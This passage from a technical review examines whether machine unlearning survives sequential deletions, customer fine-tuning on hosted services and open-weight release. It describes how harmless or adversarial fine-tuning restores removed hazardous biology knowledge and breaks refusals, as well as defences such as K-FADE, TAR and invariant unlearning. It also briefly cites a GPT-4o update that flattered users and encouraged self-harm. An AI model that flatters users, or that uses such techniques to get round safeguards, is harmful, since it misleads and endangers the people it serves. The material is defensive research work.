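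SAFER did less well on MUFAC, where the task is to estimate a person's age group from a face photograph. Each round removed 20 people. The retrained reference still got most of their age groups right, since a network can judge the age of a stranger. After the first round, SAFER's accuracy on the removed people was 71.9%, close to the reference's 73.7%. After the third, its accuracy on the people removed earlier was 78.7%, while the reference's was 66.8%. This is probably because the removed people's age groups remain in use, so training on everyone else keeps raising the scores of the same labels. Many real deletion requests resemble this case more than the other two, because the person's data is removed but the model's task stays the same.

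### Long sequences of requests

A service that runs for years could go through many more than three rounds. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied five unlearning methods to dozens of successive requests, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

On Tiny-ImageNet, when each request covered a random 1% of the training data, all five methods got worse at removing new data. Accuracy on the data in the last request was on average about 33% higher than when the same method handled a single request on a fresh model. When each request covered a whole class, SalUn and a method that assigns random labels continued to remove new classes fairly well, but the model later recognised some of the removed classes again. With SalUn, these included most of the classes removed between roughly the 35th and 60th requests, though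 that finding comes from a single random seed.

Shi and colleagues explain both failures with a linear model, in which each request multiplies the weights by a matrix and adds a constant. Suppose the successive forget sets rely on the same features, and the forget loss outweighs the retain loss along those shared directions. Each request then stretches the weights there by a factor of at least 1 + ρ, where ρ is a positive number, so n requests give

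growth ≥ (1 + ρ)^n

With ρ at 0.05, 60 requests would stretch the weights about 19-fold. Something has to offset this growth for the model to stay usable. Later updates can either avoid the shared directions, which weakens new removals, or counteract earlier updates, which undoes old removals.

The proof covers the growth but not its link to the two failures. That link is an interpretation, though the measurements are consistent with it. As removal got worse, updates became smaller and the share of each update that lay in the shared directions fell. Shi and colleagues call this share the energy ratio and suggest that developers monitor it. However, they estimated the shared directions from the whole sequence of updates, and a developer partway through would have only the earlier ones. They offer the ratio as a warning and a guide for future methods, but they do not offer a tested remedy.

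### Deleted images that reappear

Image generators can recover individual training pictures in the same way. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted up to 300 portraits (1% of the data), one after another, from a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. A portrait counted as forgotten if the model's reconstruction of it scored below 0.7 on a measure of image copying. The reappearance rate is the share of portraits forgotten right after their own deletion that were no longer forgotten at the end.

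The first two columns of figures are averages over three training seeds. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates across three different sets of 200 portraits.

| Method | After 50 deletions | After 300 deletions | Range across three sets of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 2.0% | 7.9% | 5.5–20.5% |
| EraseDiff | 12.3% | 53.9% | 7.2–40.8% |
| ReTrack | 2.2% | 49.8% | 8.4–20.1% |
| FU | 0.7% | 19.1% | 1.0–34.2% |
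| Prompt-Free | 22.7% | 52.3% | 37.0–43.0% |
| LASTING | 0.0% | 3.1% | 1.0–2.5% |

In a trial with 50 deletions, ReTrack would have looked about as durable as SISS, but by 300 deletions, half of its removals had been undone. The last column shows that any single trial can be misleading, since FU restored 1% of one set of portraits and 34% of another.

Some deletions were weaker than others from the start. Kim and colleagues made small changes to each deleted portrait and measured how far the model's error could fall:

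recovery accessibility = (error on the portrait − lowest error found nearby) / error on the portrait

If the error is 0.10 on the portrait and 0.06 on a slightly altered copy, the measure is 0.4. Portraits with higher values were more likely to reappear within the next 30 deletions. Across four methods, the measure ranked a portrait that returned above one that stayed forgotten 67% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could help a developer choose which deletions to recheck first, but it is too unreliable to justify skipping any of them.

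LASTING, the proposed fix, searches for the altered copy that the model can still reconstruct most easily and unlearns that copy instead of the original. In a test with 200 deletions, unlearning a random nearby copy raised the reappearance rate from 5.5% to 23.7%, while LASTING lowered it to 2.5%.

LASTING's advantage was smaller on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After 30 deletions, the reappearance rate was 5.9% with LASTING and 6.9% with ReTrack, but ReTrack had more images forgotten at the end (93.3% against 88.3%).

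These experiments on successive deletions all used image models, so their rates don't carry over to language models. A developer of language models should still run the removal test after each new deletion, for the earlier targets as well as the new one. Grouping requests into batches reduces the number of runs but leaves each person's data in the model for longer. Training the next base model without any of the deleted records starts the sequence of deletions over.

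### Keeping enough to check old removals

Researchers can measure these failures because they keep the deleted data. Park and colleagues kept photographs of the removed people for testing, although their methods could not use earlier forget sets in later rounds, just as a developer who had destroyed the data could not. A developer who keeps none of the deleted data cannot check whether an earlier removal still holds.

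A useful record of each removal would include the checkpoints before and after it, the unlearning method and its settings, and the retain set. It would also include the test questions, the model's answers, the largest acceptable rise in the score, and every later training stage. The developer should store the forget set and test questions where no training pipeline can collect them, since a test file that ends up in the training data would teach the model the removed facts again.

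For hazardous knowledge, the developer can restrict access to the forget set and test with questions such as those in WMDP. For copyrighted books, the rights holder still has the text and can supply passages for testing. Testing is harder for personal data, because the tester usually needs someone's address to check whether a model has forgotten it.

No workaround is fully satisfactory. The developer could keep a few questions under restricted access and delete everything else, but it would still be holding personal data. The person who asked for the deletion could hold the questions instead, though few people will want to take part in every software update. The developer could also store a hash of the answer, a scrambled form that still allows exact matching. But a date of birth has so few possible values that anyone with the hash could try them all, and exact matching would miss paraphrases.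 Planted facts avoid personal data but give only indirect evidence about the real records.

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*. Most unlearning methods need the forget set, the data to be removed, so a person's data stays in storage after they ask for its deletion, sometimes for months if the organisation processes requests in batches. A breach during that time would expose it. Newatia and colleagues read the EU's data protection regulation as permitting temporary retention for unlearning. Keeping the data indefinitely for future tests would go further than that.

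Their method, RELOAD, replaces the forget set with a gradient saved at the end of training. The gradient of a summed loss over all the training data is the sum of the gradients for its parts, so the developer can find the missing part by subtraction:

gradient(forget set) = gradient(all data) − gradient(retain set)

RELOAD takes one gradient-ascent step in this direction, resets the weights that the calculation ties most closely to the forget set, and fine-tunes on retained data. The saved gradient has one 16-bit number per weight, so it would take about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. On TOFU, RELOAD successfully removed two authors (1%), but when it removed 5% or 10%, the model's general usefulness did not recover.

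Later fine-tuning makes the saved gradient out of date. A gradient describes the slope of the loss at one particular setting of the weights, and fine-tuning moves the weights elsewhere. If the developer subtracts a new gradient for the retain set from the old one for all the data, the result is

gradient(forget set) + [old gradient(all data) − new gradient(all data)]

The term in brackets is the error. It covers the whole training set, so it could easily be larger than the gradient for a few deleted records. Newatia and colleagues conclude that after fine-tuning, the developer must recompute the saved gradient over the original and fine-tuning data together.

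They tested this with a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar pictures. With recomputed gradients, RELOAD's accuracy on the forget set differed from the retrained reference's by 0.6 points when the forgotten pictures came from the original data, 2.9 when they came from the fine-tuning data, and 3.9 when they came from both. They did not run a comparison with the outdated gradient, so the need to recompute is supported only by the argument above, and the size of the error from using the outdated gradient is unknown.

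Recomputing requires the developer to keep the full training set while the model is in use. Newatia and colleagues consider this normal industry practice, with each record stored until its owner asks for deletion. That works for the first removal, but once the developer has destroyed a record, it cannot compute a new gradient that includes that record. RELOAD therefore cannot remove the record again if later training brings it back.

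## Customer fine-tuning on hosted services

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider can intervene at three points. It receives the training data before the job starts, so it can search or reject it. It holds the resulting weights, which the customer normally doesn't download, so it can test, alter or delete them. It also runs the serving system, where it can inspect or block prompts and answers. The customer usually sees only the model's answers and a few training statistics.

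This control helps only if the provider knows what to look for. A developer that hosts its own model has the forget set, the test questions and the weights from before unlearning. A cloud company that hosts another developer's unlearned model may have none of these, and would need at least the test questions from the developer.

### How a harmless job undoes a removal statement

Suppose a provider states that its model scores 32% on a four-option test of hazardous biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A tutoring company then uploads a file of school mathematics problems to fine-tune the model. The file contains no biology, so a content check finds nothing wrong with it. If the model behaves like the RMU version of Zephyr, the company's private copy will then score about 59% on the biology test.

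The provider's statement is still true of the model it tested, but not of the one it now serves to this customer. The tutoring company has no reason to ask about viruses, and nobody else outside the provider can query the private copy, so the discrepancy could last as long as the copy stays in service.

LoRA makes the problem easier to miss because the base model's file never changes. Each adapted layer computes with W + U + BA, where W is the original weights, U is the unlearning update and BA is the customer's adapter. A check that W + U is intact will pass even if BA cancels much of U, so the provider has to run the removal test with the adapter attached.

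A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise the model's refusals of harmful requests. Ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened these refusals to some extent, so customers could cause this damage unintentionally. The experiments tested refusals, not whether removed knowledge returned, so they don't show how often commercial fine-tuning would reverse unlearning.

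### What providers check

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three common defences: filtering the training data, evaluating the fine-tuned model, and moderating its use after deployment. OpenAI and Microsoft both document such checks.

According to Microsoft's fine-tuning documentation, the service screens training data for harmful content, such as hate, self-harm and violence, before training begins, and the job fails if any of it exceeds a set severity. After training, the service evaluates the model for potentially harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. For deployed models, Microsoft's *Transparency note* lists guardrails, formerly called content filters, and abuse detection.

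OpenAI runs safety checks on its models, "including all fine-tuned models", according to its developer guide *Safety checks*. When a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI may delay a response while it runs more checks, and stop the request if a check fails. It may also restrict or block users for risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

Neither company presents any of these checks as a test for removed knowledge. A model could pass a test for harmful responses and still have regained what unlearning removed. A correct answer to a WMDP question, for example, might not count as a harmful response, and someone's deleted address or a passage from a novel would be even less likely to trigger a check for hate or violence. This matters only if the base model went through unlearning, and it is unclear whether any of these companies' hosted models did.

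A provider that added a removal test would also need to know how stable its results were. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether safety scores hold up across random seeds, numbers of epochs and repeated sampling of answers, using 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two base models and two datasets. The provider's own test can change too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset had passed OpenAI's evaluation once and failed later with the same seed and settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. One customer's report doesn't show how common the problem was, but it is a good reason to record the version of the test with each result.

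OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Active customers can run training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company notice quoted in another forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts off the base model they depend on, according to a reply in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*. Models that customers have already trained will therefore still need to be checked after new jobs end.

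### How K-FADE unlearns

If a customer's model fails a removal test, the provider can try repeating the unlearning. McKinney and colleagues designed K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure) partly for this situation. It computes an unlearning update that a provider can store and add to the weights again after later training.

K-FADE tries to raise the model's loss on the forget set while changing its outputs on the retain set as little as possible. It measures the change in outputs by KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. For a small change δ to the weights,

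KL divergence on the retain set ≈ ½ × δᵀGδ

G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which describes how sensitive the retained outputs are to changes in each weight and each pair of weights. There is no linear term in δ because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the weights haven't moved.

Ordinary gradient ascent moves the weights along g, the gradient of the forget loss. A Gauss-Newton step multiplies g by the inverse of G, which shrinks movement in directions that would disturb retained behaviour. The complete step is

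r = (G + λI)⁻¹g

new weights = old weights + α × r / √(gᵀr)

α is the step size, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the inversion stable. I is the identity matrix, so adding λI to G increases each diagonal entry by λ. Dividing by the square root makes steps with the same α cause roughly the same KL divergence, however large the gradient is.

A model with only two weights shows the benefit. Suppose that increasing either weight by 1 raises the forget loss by 1, but the retained outputs are much more sensitive to weight A, so that G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Leaving out λ and the scaling by α, the two methods give:

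| Method | Change in A | Change in B | Rise in forget loss | KL divergence on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50.5 |
| Gauss-Newton | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.505 |

The Gauss-Newton step achieves about half as much forgetting with a hundredth of the disturbance.

For a real model, G is far too large to store. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of G would have about 280 trillion entries. K-FADE uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC then replaces the layer's part of G with two matrices of 16.8 million entries each, which are much easier to invert. A refined version, EK-FAC, makes another pass over the data to correct the approximation.

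On Zephyr-7B-beta, McKinney and colleagues took four steps on the WMDP biology texts and then four on the cybersecurity texts, recomputing G before each step. They compared the result with RMU and ELM, a method that trains the model to write harmless, coherent text about the removed subject. The KL column gives the average divergence from the original model on answers to 30,000 general instructions.

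| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Fluency (out of 10) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods suppressed the hazardous subjects about equally well before further training. K-FADE disturbed the other answers least on average, but it still failed severely in some cases. When asked how a virus enters a host cell, the K-FADE model produced gibberish. RMU caused similar failures on texts about smallpox and Ebola, while ELM damaged the model's ability to explain simple computer programs. A customer building a biology tutor would notice K-FADE's side effects much more than one sorting invoices would.

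K-FADE also has no formal guarantee of removal. For linear models with a suitable loss, a Gauss-Newton step provably approximates retraining without the forget set, but neural networks are not linear, and McKinney and colleagues don't know how large the error is. They also exclude cases where people withdraw permission to use their data, because their method prioritizes keeping the model useful. A provider therefore couldn't rely on K-FADE alone to show that it had met a deletion request.

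### Adding the stored update again

To reuse the work, the provider keeps the difference between the unlearned and original weights:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

This takes one addition per changed weight and needs no further training. In the WMDP experiment, K-FADE changed two matrices in each of four layers, about 6.5% of Zephyr's weights, or just under 1 gigabyte at 16 bits each. The provider has to guard the update as carefully as the original model, since anyone who also has the unlearned weights can subtract it and recover the original.

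McKinney and colleagues tested how well this works after fine-tuning. They trained all the weights of the K-FADE, RMU and ELM versions of Zephyr, and of the original model as a control, for 200 steps with eight examples per step. The training data was general Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the biology forget set.

Nearly all the biology performance returned within those 200 steps. Even the Wikipedia text brought the RMU and ELM models back to the original score. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia text best but was still vulnerable to training on related documents. Its advantage on Wikipedia text may not extend to other general data, because K-FADE used text from the same collection to calculate which weight changes would disturb the model least.

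Re-adding the stored update lowered the biology scores again, even for models that had trained directly on the forget set. K-FADE's update worked best of the three. But McKinney and colleagues say only that this recovered "some unlearning performance", which is weaker than restoring the model to its state before fine-tuning. The effect on models that had just relearned the material suggests that the update suppresses answers on the subject regardless of what the model has learned. That may be enough to block hazardous answers, but it is poor evidence that someone's data has been removed from the weights.

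A simplified example shows both the benefit and the main drawback. It uses one number for the strength of the removed knowledge and another for an unwanted side effect, such as gibberish in answers about cell biology. The unlearning update lowers the first number by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.1.

| Stage | Removed knowledge | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| After unlearning | 0.4 | 0.1 |
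| After customer fine-tuning | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After adding the update again | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Fine-tuning reversed most of the removal but left the side effect in place, so adding the update again doubled the side effect. If the provider added the update again after each of four more jobs, the side effect would reach 0.6. If the provider instead added only five-sixths of the update after the first job, the knowledge would return to 0.4 and the side effect would be about 0.18.

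The arithmetic assumes that the update has the same effect on the fine-tuned weights as on the original ones, and that the effects of separate weight changes add up. Neither assumption holds exactly for a neural network. K-FADE calculated g and G at the earlier weights, and its approximations are accurate only for small changes. The side effect could also grow faster than in the table. Under the formula for KL divergence, doubling a weight change quadruples the side effect, unless fine-tuning has already reversed part of the change.

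When Newatia and colleagues fine-tuned their image classifier, its accuracy on the new pictures rose from 30.8% to 99.2%. They recomputed their saved gradient instead of reusing it. McKinney and colleagues found that an old update can still help a fine-tuned model, but how much it helps probably depends on how far the customer's training has moved the weights.

Experiments on very small networks suggest one reason adding the update again can work. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes networks that learned logical formulas with several clauses and then had one clause erased. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring the erased clause back, and nearly all of the measured weight change ran parallel to the direction of the erasure. If a language model behaved the same way, adding the update again would push the weights back along the same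 line.

Wang and colleagues found that NPO's unlearning update and ordinary fine-tuning moved language models' weights in opposite directions. This fits the explanation above, but it doesn't show that the knowledge returns only along that direction. Weight changes in other directions may also help restore it. Re-applying the update would not cancel those changes, which could be one reason why it restores only some of the removal.

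It is unclear whether the K-FADE models ended up with the update in their weights once or twice. McKinney and colleagues describe the method as fine-tuning a copy of the original model and then adding the update once, but they describe the experiment as fine-tuning models that have already gone through unlearning, as in the table above. A provider could choose either. Adding the update only once, after fine-tuning, avoids doubling its side effects, but the customer's training then takes place on a model that still has the hazardous knowledge. If the provider forgot to add the update, it would serve the model with none of that knowledge removed. The update might also interfere with the customer's new skill, which would have developed without it.

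### Repairs for lost refusals

Researchers have developed many ways to repair a model that stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, and some use the same arithmetic as a stored unlearning update. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a library of such methods that covers patches to finished weights, changes to the fine-tuning process, unlearning methods, and adjustments to internal activations while the model answers. They classify Antidote, a 2025 method for restoring safety after harmful fine-tuning, as a patch to finished weights.

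None of this shows that Antidote or SafeTune can remove knowledge again after it has returned. Seth and colleagues say they apply unlearning methods "to refusal rather than to knowledge removal", and they score repairs mainly by how often the model refuses harmful requests. A model can refuse a direct question while still having the answer, which is what developers try to prevent by unlearning hazardous knowledge.

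Refusal scores can also be a poor guide to which fine-tuning jobs undo unlearning. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Training on mathematics lowered the average by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Yet in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on mathematics problems undid most of the unlearning that RMU had achieved on Zephyr. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is not exact, but a provider that measured only refusals could easily classify a mathematics job as low risk.

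The repairs are still useful evidence about adding stored weight changes. One SafeTune method, task arithmetic, subtracts a base model's weights from those of a safety-trained version and adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model. In one case, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations had lowered its refusal rate on the HarmBench test from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adding a fifth of the difference raised the rate to 72.0%, while accuracy on MedMCQA, a test of medical knowledge, fell only from 50.6% to 50.0%.

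At full strength, the same kind of patch reduced refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. K-FADE's formula also adds its update at full strength, but it calculates the update differently, so the result may be better. A provider should test this before applying the update to every customer's model.

### The cost to the customer's task

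McKinney and colleagues measured biology scores after reapplying the update, but not whether the models kept what they had learned from fine-tuning. This is a serious gap for a commercial service, because the customer has paid for that skill. K-FADE caused little disturbance on general instructions, which is encouraging, but that result comes from before any fine-tuning, and an average over general instructions is weak evidence about a specialised task.

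The methods for repairing refusals varied widely in how well they preserved the model's performance on the customer's task. On a Llama model trained on mathematics, one method that changes the fine-tuning process raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while SCRUB reduced accuracy to zero. Seth and colleagues ran each comparison only once, so small differences mean little, but a fall to zero is hard to explain as noise.

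A provider can measure how much the repair harms the customer's task by using examples that the customer kept out of training. It would add the stored update at several strengths, such as a quarter, a half and full strength, then run the removal test and the customer's examples on each version. The lowest strength that passes the removal test is a natural choice if the customer's task still works. The provider should get the customer's approval for any loss of performance, because damaging a medical assistant or an accounting tool without the customer's knowledge creates a new risk.

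Customers in fields close to the removed subject will be the hardest to serve. A vaccine company may want a model that explains how viruses enter cells, and K-FADE damaged that kind of answer. There may be no update strength that satisfies both the company and the removal test. In that case, the provider has to decide whether the company should have access to the knowledge.

### Other ways to handle a failed removal

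Providers can screen customer data at little expense, but a file that bears little resemblance to the forget set can still undo unlearning, and strict screening blocks legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers complain that the service rejected files they considered clean, and one says it blocked a dataset a month after accepting it. The complaints are unverified, but they show how a provider with a stricter filter could lose business and trust.

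The most direct alternative to adding a stored update is to run unlearning again on the customer's current weights. The provider can include the customer's data in the retain set to protect the new skill. This takes more computation than adding a stored update. On the TOFU benchmark with the small model Phi-1.5, fitting the full version of G for K-FADE took about as long as retraining on the benchmark's data. Using K-FAC or a smaller sample of the retain set reduced that time. McKinney and colleagues found that fitting time grew roughly in proportion to model size in tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but a service with thousands of private models would have to repeat the fitting for each one.

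As a compromise, the provider could save computation by keeping the original G and recomputing only g for each customer's model. McKinney and colleagues note that a precomputed G makes later unlearning requests very fast, but they did not test it on models fine-tuned after G was computed. Repeating the unlearning can also leave knowledge that further training will restore, so the provider would have to repeat the removal test if the customer trained the model again.

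If neither repair works well enough, the provider can filter inputs and outputs. Filters run outside the model, so fine-tuning doesn't weaken them. An output filter can block answers that contain long matches with a copyrighted text, or use a classifier to block dangerous biology instructions. An input filter can reject a question before the model answers, which saves computing time.

A filter leaves the knowledge in the weights, however, and may miss it in a paraphrase, a translation or an answer spread over several messages. A strict biology filter will also block ordinary questions from students and researchers. For personal data, the filter may need a list of the details it must block, so the provider would have to keep storing them. Filtering therefore suits hazardous knowledge and copied passages better than deletion requests, and a provider that relies on it should say that it blocks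 certain answers, not that it has removed the information.

The last option is for the provider to refuse a job or withhold the finished model. Rejecting risky jobs in advance is unlikely to work well because the evidence on which jobs are risky is too weak. Withholding a finished model that fails the removal test is more accurate, but the customer may already have paid for the training. If the test wrongly fails 2.5% of sound models, a provider that runs 1,000 jobs will wrongly reject about 25 models, so it should repeat the test with new questions before withholding a model.

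A provider can sensibly test every customer's model first, try the stored update on those that fail, and run unlearning again only where the update doesn't work or degrades the customer's model too much. Filters can run throughout as a second layer of protection. The provider has to do most of this work, regardless of who is legally responsible for the modified model, because the customer has neither the weights nor the removal test. Barez and colleagues write that existing ways of verifying removal give only "probabilistic guarantees", so even when a model passes, the provider should state what it tested and when rather than promise that the knowledge is gone.

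## Releasing open weights

A hosting provider can test each customer's model and repeat the unlearning if removed knowledge comes back. A developer that publishes weights gives up both options. It also can't rely on input and output filters, because anyone who runs the model can switch them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

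When a developer releases a model's weights, unlearning has to survive training that other people choose, on data the developer never sees. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an average case, in which an ordinary user undoes a safeguard by accident, from a worst case, in which an adversary undoes it on purpose. The developer faces both, and a method that does well in the average case can still do badly in the worst.

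### Invariant unlearning

Wang and colleagues designed invariant unlearning for the average case. The method includes a sample of later training in the unlearning process. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, a 2019 technique for training one model to work well in several environments. Invariant unlearning treats each fine-tuning dataset as an environment.

The developer first picks an ordinary dataset unrelated to the forget set, such as GSM8K. At each unlearning step, it takes a batch of examples from that dataset and treats the model's output as if it were multiplied by a number w, which is always 1. It then calculates how quickly the loss on the batch would change if w moved slightly. The square of that slope is a penalty:

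total loss = forget loss + γ × retain loss + λ × (slope of the fine-tuning loss at w = 1)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope is steep, a small change to the weights would noticeably lower the model's loss on the new task, so later training would change the weights more strongly. The penalty moves the unlearned model towards weights that later training would change less.

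For example, suppose a task has two possible answers, the model scores them 2 and 0, and w multiplies those scores. The scores correspond to probabilities of 88% and 12%. The slope is the average score under the model's own probabilities minus the average score of the right answers. If the first answer is always right, the slope is 0.88 × 2 − 2 = −0.24, and the penalty is about 0.06 before multiplying by λ. If the first answer is right 88% of the time, the slope is 1.76 − 1.76 = 0, and there is no penalty.

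In this example, the penalty disappears when the model's confidence matches its accuracy. That is a much weaker condition than requiring later training to leave the weights unchanged, which would stop users from teaching the model anything. Because the condition is so weak, the formula alone can't explain why removed biology knowledge would stay removed.

Wang and colleagues support their explanation by comparing the direction of the fine-tuning update with that of the unlearning update. After plain NPO, the cosine similarity between them was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning update. After invariant unlearning, the similarity was 0.09, so fine-tuning moved the weights almost at right angles to the unlearning update and no longer reversed it.

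The table gives forget quality for Zephyr-7B-beta on the WMDP biology questions. The "average" and "lowest" columns cover the same six ordinary tasks as before. The next column gives forget quality after later training on 60 passages from the forget set. The MMLU scores are from before any fine-tuning.

| Method | Before | Average after six tasks | Lowest of the six | After forget-set passages | MMLU |
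|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 57.5 |
| RMU, invariant | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 57.6 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 56.7 |
| NPO, invariant | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 55.5 |

With the penalty, ordinary fine-tuning undid about 10% of RMU's removal instead of 84%. The models learned their new tasks about as well as with plain RMU, averaging 82.3% accuracy compared with 82.4%. Each average again covers three points in training, but the epoch-by-epoch curves show only a slight loss of forget quality by the end.

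The protection was weaker when the model was fine-tuned on the removed material itself. Training on sixty passages from the forget set lowered the invariant RMU model's forget quality from 0.68 to 0.54, much more than any ordinary task did. On the MUSE news articles, the score for copied wording stayed at zero in nearly every case. The removal of factual knowledge held up less well, with a KnowMem score of 48.7 after training on pronoun puzzles, compared with 65.0 for plain NPO.

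### Why one dataset was enough

To be useful, the method must also protect against datasets that aren't in the penalty, because a developer can't list every dataset that users might choose. Wang and colleagues used only GSM8K in the penalty, yet the invariant RMU model's forget quality was 0.67 after training on news topics and 0.64 after training on GSM8K itself.

Adding two more datasets to the penalty didn't help. The average after fine-tuning was 0.64 for RMU with three datasets and 0.65 with one. For NPO it was 0.52 with three and 0.56 with one, and the three-dataset version also lost about four more points on MMLU. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is harder for the optimiser to find an unlearning direction compatible with several fine-tuning directions at once.

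Using the forget set as the sample dataset also worked less well than using GSM8K. The forget loss lowers accuracy on that data, while the penalty may raise it, so the two terms conflict.

These comparisons make one unrelated dataset a sensible starting point, but the evidence comes from a few public datasets and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The penalty strength λ also needs tuning. A value of 0.05 did little to protect the removal, and values above 0.1 could weaken it before any fine-tuning.

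### The cost of simulating an attack

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) is a 2024 approach that needs more computation. It first unlearns the hazardous knowledge with a method similar to RMU. It then uses meta-learning, in which the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack, checks how much knowledge came back, and adjusts the starting weights so that less will return next time. The adjustment takes a lot of computation because it requires tracing the effect of the starting weights through each simulated run.

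Wang and colleagues compared TAR, invariant unlearning, and latent adversarial training (LAT) on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LAT disturbs the model's internal activations during unlearning so that the removal doesn't depend on one exact internal state.

| Method | Before | Average after six tasks | Lowest of the six | MMLU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 56.8 | 15 minutes |
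| LAT | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 57.8 | 21 minutes |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 58.6 | 7,442 minutes |
| NPO, invariant | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 57.7 | 118 minutes |

Invariant unlearning and TAR tied at 0.70, but TAR took just over five days and invariant unlearning about two hours. The tie applies to six harmless tasks, whereas TAR's developers built it to withstand attackers. All four methods lowered general knowledge from the original model's MMLU score of 62.4.

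### Other ways to make removal last

Sharpness-aware unlearning, which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for weights where the removal survives small changes in any direction. At each step, it finds the small shift in the weights that would do most to restore the removed knowledge, then trains the model so that even the shifted version stays unlearned:

total loss = worst forget loss within a small distance of the current weights + γ × retain loss

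In tests by Wang and colleagues, the sharpness-aware version of RMU was the strongest defence against fine-tuning on the 60 forget-set passages. Its forget quality fell from 0.66 to 0.60, while that of the invariant version fell from 0.68 to 0.54. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a design that assumes knowledge of the attack. They don't report how the sharpness-aware version fared on the six ordinary tasks, so this result doesn't show that it is the better choice for preventing unlearning from being undone by accident.

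Weight-space regularisation moves the unlearned model far from the original so that later training is less likely to lead back to it. One method is to shrink the weights steadily during unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues report that methods built on this idea resisted relearning better than existing ones, but their evidence comes from image classifiers. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found that distance from the original model only weakly predicted relearning in language models unlearned on TOFU, so a developer shouldn't treat a large change in the weights as proof that the unlearning will last.

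Paraphrasing the forget set is probably the easiest method to add to an existing pipeline. Yoon and colleagues reword each question several ways before unlearning, so that the model can't appear to forget a fact when it has only lost one wording. "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" might become "Which writer comes from Kuwait City?" or "Name the novelist whose birthplace is Kuwait City." Yoon and colleagues report that this consistently reduced relearning, sped up forgetting and did less damage to the model's usefulness. Paraphrasing suits facts better than copyrighted passages, where the developer also has to remove the original wording.

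The 23-point gap between invariant and plain RMU is larger than the 9.9-point average improvement from the 2026 defence by Li, Tao and colleagues, but the models and tests differed too much to rank the two methods. Some of the strongest recent results come from changing the original training, which isn't possible for a finished model.

### Claims that fail under different tests

TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues point out that most of these were the same attack with different settings. They reran three of the tests on the published model with the original code, five times each with different random seeds.

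In the original results, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed at chance in two of the tests and reached about 45% in the third. In the reruns, the highest accuracy was above 60% in all three, close to the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before TAR. The original figures fell within the range of the reruns, so they weren't wrong, but one run per setting couldn't show how often the safeguard failed.

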